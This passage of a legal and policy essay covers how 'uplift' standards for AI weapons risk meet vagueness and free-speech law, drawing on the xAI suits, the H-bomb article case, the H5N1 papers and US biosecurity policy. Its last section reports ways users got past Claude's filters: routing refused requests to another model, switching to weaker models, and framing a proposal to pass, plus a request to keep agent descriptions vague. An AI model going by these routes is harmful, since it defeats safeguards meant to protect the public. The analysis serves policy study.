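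But reasonable care has meaning because courts have applied it to many thousands of accidents, and they have not done this with uplift. Companies that use the uplift wording in good faith also find it hard to apply, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5. Courts could clarify the wording over time, but the first defendants would be judged while it was still unclear. The courts also might not succeed, since nine years of decisions had not clarified the clause in *Johnson*.

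A knowledge requirement helps if it refers to something a person can check. In *Holder*, that was whether a group was on a government list or engaged in terrorism. A law could similarly penalize a developer that knew its model had exceeded a specified score on a specified test. Penalizing a developer that "knew the model would provide material uplift" would repeat the fault in the children's privacy law.

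A vagueness challenge to SB 53's entire definition would probably fail, because much of what the definition covers is clear and the law's penalties are civil. A company would have a better case if it were fined for not reporting a borderline contribution, but a weak one if it were fined for breaking its own published framework, because it chose that framework's wording.

### Lawsuits against AI laws

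Elon Musk's company xAI has brought the main vagueness claims against state AI laws. Its first suit challenged a California law that requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering twelve listed topics. xAI objected that the law does not define "dataset" or "data point" and that the list is incomplete, so a company cannot know what else to disclose. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the March ruling in the case.

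Judge Jesus Bernal found xAI's vagueness claim unlikely to succeed. He noted that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease in its own complaint. He also noted that a statute can be clear enough without a list, so an incomplete list is probably sufficient. He refused to consider how the law treats systems licensed from other developers, because xAI had not alleged that it had any. The ruling only denied a preliminary injunction, and IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. If the reasoning stands, a developer challenging an uplift law as vague will need to describe a real model and a real doubt about how the law applies to it.

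xAI's second suit, in April 2026, attacked a Colorado law that requires developers of "high-risk" systems to take "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026). Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* reports that xAI called "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "algorithmic discrimination" inadequately defined. It also argued that the vagueness invited arbitrary enforcement, since only the state attorney general enforces the law.

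The US Justice Department joined the case, but its complaint rests on equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). Meanwhile, Colorado lawmakers advanced a narrower version of the law that relied more on disclosure, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Replacing a law can end a dispute before a court decides whether the original wording was too vague.

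Not every suit by an AI company includes a vagueness claim. In July, xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only free speech claims. The court refused an injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, and xAI appealed.

### Repairing the wording

Legislators can cure most of the vagueness in an uplift standard, but each method costs something.

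A statute could define a covered model as one that raises the share of people who complete a named stand-in task by more than 10 percentage points, compared with a group using web search without AI. It would specify people with some college biology but no professional laboratory experience. A developer could test its model against this definition, but the number would be partly arbitrary, the task would become outdated, and the statute would not cover a model that helped only with a different route to the same weapon.

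An agency could update the definition more easily than a legislature. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI, urges legislators to settle definitions in the statute's text because *Loper Bright* weakened federal agencies' authority to interpret statutes. But under *Loper Bright*, Congress may still expressly authorize an agency to define a term, contrary to what the handbook suggests. Congress would have to write that authorization into the statute, and under *Fox* the agency could apply each change only to later conduct.

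A statute could include examples, stating that diagnosing a failed step in making a pathogen counts as assistance and that explaining how vaccines work does not. Under Bernal's reasoning, the list would not have to be complete. But mismatched examples can make a standard less clear. Justice Antonin Scalia compared the list of crimes in the *Johnson* clause to a list of "shades of red" that included navy blue. Detailed examples of dangerous help would also show attackers what to ask for.

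A safe harbor could make a developer immune from penalties if it registered a trial in advance, followed a published design and stayed below a stated margin. This would give companies certainty and a reason to run good trials. It would also encourage them to train models to do well on that test, and the immunity would remain even if users later found a more dangerous use. California's children's privacy law included a milder version, which gave businesses 90 days to correct a violation after a warning. That could work for a badly written safety framework, but it would be of little use after an attack had killed 50 people.

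Before releasing a model, a developer could submit its evidence to the regulator and ask for an advance ruling on whether the model crosses the threshold. US companies can already ask the Justice Department whether a planned payment abroad would break the law against foreign bribery, and the department must answer within 30 days of receiving a complete request. Similar rulings on AI models would give developers fair notice in the cases that a definition leaves unclear. The regulator would need scientists able to judge uplift trials quickly, and the developer would have to disclose sensitive results. The regulator would also have to publish at least a summary of its reasons so that other companies could learn from them and check whether it treated everyone alike.

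## United States v. Progressive: whether compiled public information can be restricted

Even a clear law can violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. The conflict is hardest to resolve when the facts in a dangerous text are already public and only their arrangement is new, as in a chatbot's summary of fifty papers. The best-known American ruling on compiled information came in United States v. Progressive, a 1979 case in which the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

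### The article and the lawsuit

*The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, had asked a freelance writer, Howard Morland, to look into the secrecy around nuclear weapons. Morland had an economics degree, five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, and no security clearance. He spent six months reading, touring weapons plants and interviewing government employees, and then wrote an account of how the bomb works.

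In February 1979 the editors sent the Department of Energy a draft to check for technical accuracy. According to Warren's (1979) ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, officials replied that parts of the draft were "restricted data" and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused, and the government sued on March 8.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines restricted data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. Ordinary information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but restricted data is "born secret," as Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?*, so the Act applies even to a student who works out such data alone. The Act forbids anyone to disclose the data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and it lets the Attorney General ask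 a court to prevent the disclosure.

A court order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, which American courts presume unconstitutional. *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) left a narrow exception for information such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation.

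### The dispute over uplift

Both sides relied on written statements from scientists, and *The United States vs. The Progressive* reprints excerpts from them. Several of the magazine's experts swore that a competent physicist could derive everything in the article from public sources, and one said this would take hours rather than years. Others said the article lacked the calculations and the knowledge of materials that a country would need to build a weapon.

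The government's experts replied that earlier publications mixed correct hints with incorrect ones, so turning them into a design took extensive analysis and creativity. One noted that the countries with hydrogen bombs had taken two to nine years to develop them after their first atomic explosion. On this view, the article would save a country time by showing it which direction to take.

The two sides used different baselines. The magazine compared the article with what a physicist who already knew what to look for could work out, while the government compared it with the progress of a weapons program that might spend years on a design that would never work. Some of the experts who called the derivation easy had read the article first, and a solution usually looks more obvious to someone who has just seen it.

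The parties could have tested the claim by asking physicists without clearances to design a hydrogen bomb from library sources by a deadline. The government had already run a similar test for an ordinary atomic bomb. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory had a few young physicists with no access to secrets try to design one from public sources, and they produced a credible design. For the hydrogen bomb, the evidence was only anecdotal. George Rathjens, a professor at MIT, had challenged his graduate students for years to produce a workable design, and none had succeeded. Morland, who knew much less physics, had produced a description in six months, although people he interviewed may have let secrets slip.

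### What the judge found

Judge Robert Warren considered appointing a panel of experts to advise him but decided it would only add more opinions. He based his ruling on the written statements and the lawyers' arguments.

| Point | *The Progressive* | The government | Warren's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the facts public? | Yes, for any diligent reader | Some were, but a core was not | Some had appeared in scattered sources, but vital concepts had not |
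| Did the synthesis add anything? | No, a physicist could derive it | Yes, nobody had published these concepts together | Yes, it was more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than any publication |
| Would it save a weapon-maker time? | Not enough to matter, since most of the work remained | Yes, possibly years | It "could materially reduce" the time for certain countries |
| Was the harm direct and immediate? | No, it was conjecture | Yes | Yes |

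Warren found that Morland's article contained something new, although people often describe it as a synthesis of public facts, as Zhang and Henderson do. He therefore never had to decide whether the government could suppress an article in which every idea was already in print, which limits what the case can prove about compilation.

Warren's findings on time come close to a finding of uplift. He specified an actor (a "medium-size nation"), a baseline (the public literature) and an outcome (the time needed to get the weapon). He excluded individuals because a hydrogen bomb can't be built in a basement. But he did not say how much time the article would save, and he used the word "materially" without defining it, as California later did in its definition of catastrophic risk.

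Warren also became more certain over the course of his opinion. He wrote that the article "could possibly" help a country move faster, yet concluded that publication "will result in" direct, immediate and irreparable damage. An argument he called the "disparity of risk" connects the two statements. If he wrongly barred publication, a later court could correct the mistake, but if he wrongly allowed it, the result might be nuclear war.

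This argument requires no minimum probability of harm, so it would justify suppressing any text with some conceivable link to a catastrophe. Anthropic's "cannot rule out" rule follows a similar logic, but Warren was applying that logic to someone else's speech.

Warren offered to delay the order if both sides would meet with mediators. According to Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), the magazine's lawyer answered that the editors would not compromise their rights. Warren then issued a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until trial.

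### How the case ended

In June the magazine asked Judge Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the information was already public. A researcher had found two government reports on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, and both sides agreed that one of them revealed the essential concepts. Warren refused. The government had declassified the reports by mistake and removed them once it noticed, so in his view they had never entered the public domain. California's exclusion for public information would probably work differently, because it depends on whether people can get the information, not on whether an official meant to release it.

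Warren also dismissed recent newspaper and magazine articles that touched on the same ideas. He saw a marked difference between stating the key concepts exactly and mentioning many concepts "that may or may not be important." This distinction is the best part of his reasoning. If public sources describe ten possible methods and only one works, a reader who is shown the right one learns something that none of those sources provided, even though the method was already public.

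The lawsuit itself had the same effect. In April, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government's sworn statements had confirmed that Morland's account was broadly correct, something nobody could have known from unclassified sources. A regulator who publicly declared that a chatbot's answer gave real help toward a weapon would likewise tell attackers which answer to trust.

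On September 16 a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, published a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who had pieced together his own design from public sources. The government then dropped its case. On October 1 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit disposed of *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) with the single word "dismissed" and no reasoning. *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November.

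No sixth country claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb until India did in 1998. That is evidence against "immediate" damage, but the article could still have saved some country time. A country also needs atomic bombs, special materials and a decision to build the weapon, and lacking any of these could have caused the delay.

The case is a weak precedent. A district judge's ruling binds no other court, and this one was a preliminary order that no appeals court reviewed. It also relied on a statute about nuclear data. Warren called that statute the "most vital difference" from the Pentagon Papers case, though he added that he would have issued the injunction without it. Congress has not passed a born-secret law for biology, chemistry or hacking. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that no clear precedent lets the government impose a prior restraint because of a speculative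 risk, even an existential one.

### Compilation in other secrecy cases

The mosaic theory, common in disputes over government records, holds that harmless pieces of information can add up to a secret. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of researchers it had funded, partly because a foreign intelligence service could combine such details with others. The 2009 executive order on classified information lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a relationship that the separate items do not and that itself qualifies for classification.

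The Court applied similar reasoning to privacy in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). Journalists wanted the FBI's summary of a man's criminal record and pointed out that any arrests and convictions in it would already be in public files. The justices saw a great difference between records scattered across courthouses and a single summary, and let the FBI withhold the summary.

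These rulings recognize that the effort of compiling public information is a barrier, which is also the assumption behind a trial with an internet-only control group. But they concern what the government must hand over from its own files, and they don't let it stop private citizens from publishing what they have gathered themselves.

The main ruling on the other side is *United States v. Heine* (1945). Edmund Heine had compiled reports on American aircraft from magazines, catalogs and exhibitions and sent them to Germany before the United States entered the war. An appeals court threw out his espionage conviction because the information was public, and his extensive work collecting and condensing it did not make it secret.

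### Laws that turn on intent

Congress took a different approach to bomb-making instructions. 18 U.S.C. 842(p), passed in 1999, makes it a crime to teach someone to make or use an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about making or using one, if the speaker intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the particular recipient plans to use it that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The Justice Department had told Congress in 1997 that such instructions were already easy to find, and that a law limited in this way would be constitutional.

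The statute does not require uplift, so a prosecutor need not show that the information was new, hard to find or helpful to anyone. In 2020 a US soldier pleaded guilty under this law after sending bomb-making instructions to an undercover FBI agent.

A company that offers a chatbot to the public normally has neither kind of guilty mind. It doesn't want its users to commit murder, and it doesn't know which of them plan to. But if employees read a flagged conversation in which a user announced an attack, and they let the model go on answering, a prosecutor could argue that the company knew about the plan.

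The same approach works in civil suits. In 1993 James Perry murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland for the woman's former husband. He had followed *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and the victims' families sued its publisher, Paladin Enterprises, for aiding the murders. To get a quick ruling on free speech, Paladin conceded for the purpose of its motion that it had meant to help criminals and had helped Perry.

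A federal appeals court ruled against Paladin in *Rice v. Paladin* (1997). The First Amendment protects abstract advocacy of crime, but the court held that it does not protect detailed instructions given with the intent to assist murder. The court treated the book's thoroughness as evidence of that intent. But it warned that the First Amendment might bar liability when a publisher could merely foresee that someone would misuse its information. Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book.

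That warning matters for AI developers because they describe foreseeable misuse in their safety reports. They are more like a chemistry publisher who knows that a few readers are dangerous than like Paladin. *Rice* would help a plaintiff only against a company that marketed its model to criminals or deliberately helped one.

### Code and gun files

The disputes over computer code depend more on what the code does than on what its publisher intended. In the 1990s two professors challenged export rules that stopped them from putting encryption programs online. Appeals courts treated the human-readable code as speech in both cases, *Bernstein* and *Junger*, although the *Bernstein* court later withdrew its opinion. In 2001 another appeals court held that a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs was also speech, but it upheld the restriction because the law was aimed at what the program did.

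The issue has come up again with 3D-printed guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for printing a working plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), a federal appeals court said that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. The company lost because it had not explained which of its files expressed anything, and had declined a chance to do so.

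In April, the appeals court refused to rehear the case, as Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. In an August petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) argued that the decision had split the appeals courts over when the First Amendment covers code. The Supreme Court told New Jersey to respond, according to Edwards (2026) in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*.

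If Krause's reasoning stands, the protection a model's output gets may depend on its form. An explanation of how a weapon works resembles Morland's article, while a file that a machine can turn directly into a weapon part resembles the pistol files. The free-speech defense is weaker still for an AI agent that writes and runs an attack program, because a person might never read the code.

| Law or case | What it mainly turns on | Whether it matters that the facts were public |
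|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, as applied in *Progressive* | Content, plus reason to believe it will do harm | Only if an equally complete and reliable account was public |
| 2009 order on classified compilations | Content | Not if the compilation reveals something new |
| 18 U.S.C. 842(p) | Intent or knowledge | No |
| *Rice v. Paladin* | Intent, with detailed content as evidence of it | No |
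| New Jersey's gun-file law | What the file does and who receives it | No |
| California's SB 53 | Content and how much it contributes to harm | Yes, the law excludes public information |

SB 53 is unusual in this list because it makes public availability decisive, regardless of intent. It can leave intent out because it requires developers to plan and report, and does not punish anyone for what a model tells a user.

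### Two readings for AI output

On one reading of these cases, the compilation is the harm. If a method was out of reach because it was hard to pick out from fifty papers, a model that picks it out removes that obstacle. An exclusion for public information misses this danger if it is applied to each fact separately. Warren held that the skill needed to recognize the relevant facts and ask the right questions counted when deciding whether information was truly available. His reasoning fits a chatbot better than it fitted Morland, because Morland used that skill to write one article and a chatbot supplies it to everyone who asks.

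Zhang and Henderson go further and see "a high chance" that a developer would be liable under the Atomic Energy Act if its model assembled nuclear secrets from public sources. They suggest that a downloadable model containing such information in retrievable form might itself be born secret. A single injunction that was never reviewed on appeal is weak support for these conclusions. They also suggest that a developer's public warnings about weapons risks could help show that it had reason to expect harm. A court that accepted this would give companies a reason not to publish such warnings.

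The rival reading is that public facts remain free to share however someone arranges them. *Heine* supports this, and so does ordinary practice, since textbooks, encyclopedias and review articles are all compilations. A power to restrict dangerous arrangements has no obvious limit, particularly for chatbots, which rearrange what they learned from other texts in nearly every answer. Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the right tool once an average person can have a model reconstruct secrets, and suggest that governments might do better to intervene at a later stage.

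A controlled trial could settle the factual part of this disagreement. Researchers could give two groups the same library and the same harmless stand-in task, and give one group the compiled answer as well. If both groups did equally well, the compilation would have added nothing, and there would be no reason to restrict it. If the group with the compiled answer did far better, the developer could no longer argue that the compilation was harmless because each sentence was already public. The developer could still claim a right to publish it, which this kind of trial can't settle.

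### Whether a model's output is speech

No appeals court has decided whether a chatbot's answers are speech. The first court to face the issue, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), was hearing a mother's claim that a chatbot had contributed to her son's death. The judge was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that early stage, and the case later settled. Lyons (2026), who recounts the case in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, argues that many chatbot outputs are protected. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) defends the same view, noting that the Supreme Court has often had to deal with disturbing speech.

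Most arguments for First Amendment protection of AI output rely on the rights of users and listeners, not those of the model. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a user who speaks through a chatbot, and they give weight to the rights of listeners. Reason (2026) quoted the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who also thinks output will often be protected because of its audience. But he warned that extending the First Amendment to everything an AI does would make much of the economy impossible to regulate.

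Skeptics of free-speech protection for chatbot output argue that it lacks a speaker. Columbia Journalism Review describes a theory called "speech certainty," under which words count as speech only if the speaker knew what they were when saying them. A developer does not know what its model will answer, so the theory would leave all chatbot output unprotected. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* argues more cautiously that the leading free-speech cases are about human choices to say specific things and don't make clear who is speaking when a model generates text. Speech certainty has a serious weakness in weapons cases because it leaves out the reader's interests. A student who asks how a historical weapons program failed has an interest in the answer whether or not the developer foresaw it.

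If courts protect chatbot answers, a law restricting answers about weapons will probably face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think such a law could survive that test, since the Supreme Court upheld a restriction on speech to terrorist groups in *Holder* without proof that an attack was imminent. Evidence of uplift would help the government show that the law is narrow enough, because blocking answers that give no real help would restrict speech unnecessarily. The exclusion for public information helps for the same reason, even though it is a poor measure of uplift.

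A ban on releasing a model raises the separate question of whether the First Amendment protects the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Mark and Scher think it probably does not, because people do not use weights to communicate ideas. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and say that the *Bernstein* court declined to protect it. But Krause points out that the court expressed no opinion on object code, so the case gives their comparison less support than they suggest.

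If a court treated a release ban as a restraint on speech, Mark and Scher would expect the court to require clear standards, a quick decision, access to a judge and a burden of proof on the government. The July text of the FRONTIER Act provides most of these. It also lets courts hear constitutional claims against a provisional order, so a developer could bring a free-speech challenge on the first day of a shutdown. The clarity of the standard would be the weak point, because the bill defines an imminent risk loosely.

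## The H5N1 flu papers: expert review case by case

In 2011, the US government asked a board of scientists and security experts whether journals should publish two studies showing that bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. Judge Warren had decided the *Progressive* case without such a panel. Officials have since judged other risky biology projects in much the same way, one at a time, against a broad written test with no numerical threshold.

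### Two papers and two votes

Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one study, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison led the other. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped fund both. Each team produced an altered H5N1 flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. The results suggested that it could evolve to spread more easily between people.

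The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts that advises the US government, read both manuscripts that fall. In December 2011 the government announced the board's unanimous advice that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions but leave out details that could help "those who would seek to do harm" repeat the work. Officials would look for a way to give the full papers to scientists and health agencies that needed them.

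Supporters of full publication argued that health agencies could watch for the same genetic changes in wild viruses, and that countries sharing virus samples would resent being refused the results. Opponents replied that a pandemic could kill millions of people and that nobody can withdraw a published method. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favored publishing both papers in full after a delay.

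The NSABB met again in late March to consider revised manuscripts. All 18 voting members now supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper. They voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions, with further changes to the text. The majority thought the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance. Fouchier had also made clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, and officials had found no practical way to restrict the details to selected readers. The dissenters thought his paper could still help someone misuse the work in the near future. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

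The board considered the same experiments at both votes, but at the second it had different information, including a classified briefing that outsiders could not check. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained afterward that the organizers had arranged the March meeting to favor publication. Even if the reversal was correct, it shows that the same experts can reach opposite conclusions within months when no rule specifies how much help to an attacker is too much.

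### The "directly misapplied" test

The government published its first policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) on the opening day of the March 2012 meeting. The policy covered legitimate life-science research that "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge or products that could be "directly misapplied to pose a significant threat with broad potential consequences" to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

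This test resembles an uplift standard. "Reasonably anticipated" is close to California's "foreseeable," and "broad potential consequences" serves the same purpose as SB 53's casualty threshold, but without a number. "Directly" limits how much further work the attacker must do. In the chain of stages that Anterola and colleagues describe, a result that completes the hardest stage is easier to misapply directly than one that completes an early stage.

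However, the test does not specify an attacker or a baseline. A state laboratory might directly misapply a paper that would be useless to a student. A paper could also meet the definition but add almost nothing to an attacker's chances if another journal had published the same result a year earlier. Reviewers had to use their judgment on both points.

### How a reviewer decides

The 2012 policy applied to federal agencies, and a 2014 policy gave similar duties to the universities and companies they funded. Both listed 15 microbes and toxins and seven types of experiment, such as making a microbe more transmissible. Fouchier's study shows how a review under these rules would have gone.

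The lists determined which studies went forward for review. This study would have, because highly dangerous bird flu was among the 15 agents and making an agent spread more easily was among the seven experimental effects. A study of an unlisted microbe would not have gone forward, however alarming its results.

The reviewers then had to judge whether the work met the definition of DURC. They would consider what an attacker could do with the results, how much skill and equipment that would take, and how much was already known. This is in effect an estimate of uplift, and it raises the same dispute about compiled public information as *United States v. Progressive*. Reviewers also weighed the benefits, which company thresholds for uplift mostly leave out. If knowing about a mutation helps both an attacker and a health agency, uplift measures only the attacker's gain.

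Finally, the reviewers could attach conditions, such as changing the experiment, requiring better containment, or planning how the researchers would communicate the results. If that was not enough, the funding agency could ask the researchers to omit details, or it could classify the work or end the grant. A numerical rule like Amazon's produces the same result for everyone with the same data, but that result can only be yes or no, whereas a reviewer who thinks a project is worthwhile but risky can approve a safer version.

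Under the 2014 policy, the researcher made the first assessment, a committee at the institution decided whether the project was dual-use research of concern, and the funding agency approved the plan for reducing the risk. The record consisted mainly of the researcher's own description. Researchers could appeal the committee's finding within their institution, but not to an independent tribunal. For the flu papers, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity only gave advice, and the journals made the final decision.

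### From lists to consequences

A policy issued in May 2024 widened the lists and added stricter review for experiments that might make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger properties, and the ferret studies are the best-known example.

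The replacement took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, drops the list of microbes. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences." The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct one. In legal terms, the policy replaces much of a rule with a standard. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research.

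Work that only "could potentially" have such an outcome needs review first. The researcher must state in writing whether a proposal falls into either class, and a named official at the institution must certify the application. A committee of at least five experts helps the researcher write a full assessment of risks and benefits. A single federal board then has about 90 days to make a recommendation to the funding agency, which decides. The board must publish a yearly report on its recommendations and may audit up to a quarter of the proposals reported as raising no concern. The policy provides no appeal, though the board writes its own procedures and could add one.

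Much of the policy's wording is imprecise. Under the policy, an outcome "has the potential" to occur if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood," but the definitions of banned and reviewable research use other phrases, which the policy does not define. It defines "significant negative" consequences as "substantially negative" ones. Its examples, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, are more useful than the definition.

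The new policy also leaves unclear whether a large enough benefit can take a project out of the banned class. An agency would probably have to refuse to fund the ferret studies, since they sought greater transmissibility and a wider range of hosts, so the question of publication would not arise. But a footnote requires reviewers to weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its potential harm.

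One part of the policy gives agencies until November 17 (120 days) to issue guidance, and another gives them until January 16, 2027 (180 days). In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* was still advising institutions to watch for that guidance, and NIH research already flagged as potentially dangerous remained paused. So the government has formally replaced the old review system before researchers can fully use the new one.

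### How well review has worked

Federal reviewers have flagged few projects in most years, but they flagged many in 2025. In 2012, NIH checked 381 outside projects against the new DURC policy and identified ten as DURC. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that the Department of Health and Human Services had reviewed only three projects under a separate 2017 framework for potential pandemic pathogens. In 2025, officials paused 40 projects under the executive order. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

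These counts don't show whether reviewers were accurate, because each review used a different test and nobody knows how many projects should have been flagged. But the number flagged seems to depend heavily on how the test is worded and who applies it. The Government Accountability Office found that the 2017 framework gave agencies no standard for what they should "reasonably anticipate," so two agencies could have judged the same proposal differently.

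There is little direct evidence on how consistently different institutions decide, because most of their decisions are private. A useful study would send the same 20 anonymous proposals to 50 university committees and count how often they agreed. The best public evidence is a 2022 disagreement about a hybrid coronavirus made at Boston University. An NIH official said the team should have told the agency about the experiment. The university replied that it had no duty to do so because it had paid for the work itself.

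That dispute supports critics who found the old rules too narrow. The 15 listed agents included no coronavirus, even after the Covid-19 pandemic. The rules also relied on researchers to report their own work, although researchers have an incentive to think their projects are safe. Defenders of lists can reply that a laboratory can check a list in a minute, and that broad tests send harmless work to review along with dangerous work.

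Critics of the 2026 policy mostly make the opposite complaint. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told Huxiu's source publication that the policy was meant to chill all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that the broad categories would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats" (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). ASM's strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather invest in safer laboratories and training. Some scientists also question the pause on tuberculosis studies, since the disease spreads slowly and is treatable.

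The government can answer that the policy expressly allows developing essential medicines and countermeasures. A defender could add that tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so making it drug-resistant would be dangerous even if it spread slowly. But scientists say that antibody research with no direct link to a pathogen has also been paused, which this argument does not justify.

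The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted tighter control of this research, but he told the same publication that the policy could prove either too lenient or too strict in practice. His objection is the most relevant to uplift because he accepts the policy's aim and doubts only its wording. A researcher who fails to recognize and report banned work can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government, so a knowingly false certification could lead to heavy damages. Because the penalties are large and the test is vague, cautious researchers will probably avoid some experiments that a reviewer would have approved.

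### Anthropic's five biology cases

AI companies now make similar judgments with even less outside scrutiny. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases of working scientists using Claude for worrying biological work. It did not claim that any of them intended harm, and it withheld their names and countries.

In one case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic might have regarded this as ordinary dual-use science, but according to the application, the work would be done at a military research institute. Investigators then found a platform that disguised its users' location and sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days, and Claude later helped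 edit documents from the same research.

Another scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals, the subject of the 2011 papers. Because Anthropic's filters blocked such work on its stronger models, the scientist used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged the uplift to be "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design."

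The remaining cases mostly passed the filters. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox. The filters allowed it because the proposal emphasized weakening the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen a virus. The last two scientists used Claude to design or modify toxins, mainly for medical purposes. One told Claude to keep the descriptions of the agents vague in progress reports.

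The US research policies would have treated these cases very differently. The table assumes that each project was in the United States and had federal funding.

| Project | Would the 2012 list have covered the agent? | Likely result under the July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening chikungunya virus | No | Funding banned |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Yes | Funding banned |
| Immune evasion in viruses related to smallpox | Only if the work used smallpox virus itself | Review, if the work could strengthen a virus |
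| Designing compounds from venoms | Probably not | Allowed while it stays on a computer |
| Redesigning toxins and a viral protein | Depends on agents that Anthropic did not name | Allowed while it stays on a computer |

The last two rows follow from an exception for purely computational research, which the 2026 policy permits unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent. That is a reasonable place to draw the line for research grants, since a design on a computer can't infect anyone. A chatbot developer can't use the same line, because all of its model's help is given on a computer. For AI, Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) found that the government had chosen a monitoring group over a funding ban.

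Anthropic considered the content of each request, the institution behind it, signs of concealment, and what the model could do. It gave a clear estimate of uplift only in the bird flu case, based on reading the conversations and on the known weakness of the older models. It had no record of how quickly the scientist would have worked without Claude. In the toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from an unsupported region, which was much easier to prove than uplift. It could not ban a scientist in a supported region, such as Boston, on that ground.

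As with cyberattacks, a public reviewer could not have judged the uplift from logs alone. For the smallpox-related project, the reviewer would also have needed the full proposal, the laboratory's safety record, the earlier papers on the same genes, and the scientist's account of what the hour with Claude had replaced. If it replaced three weeks of routine writing, the model saved time but may not have made any experiment more likely to succeed. If the central idea came from Claude, as Anthropic's account suggests is possible, the uplift could be much larger. An independent virologist could judge how original the idea was.

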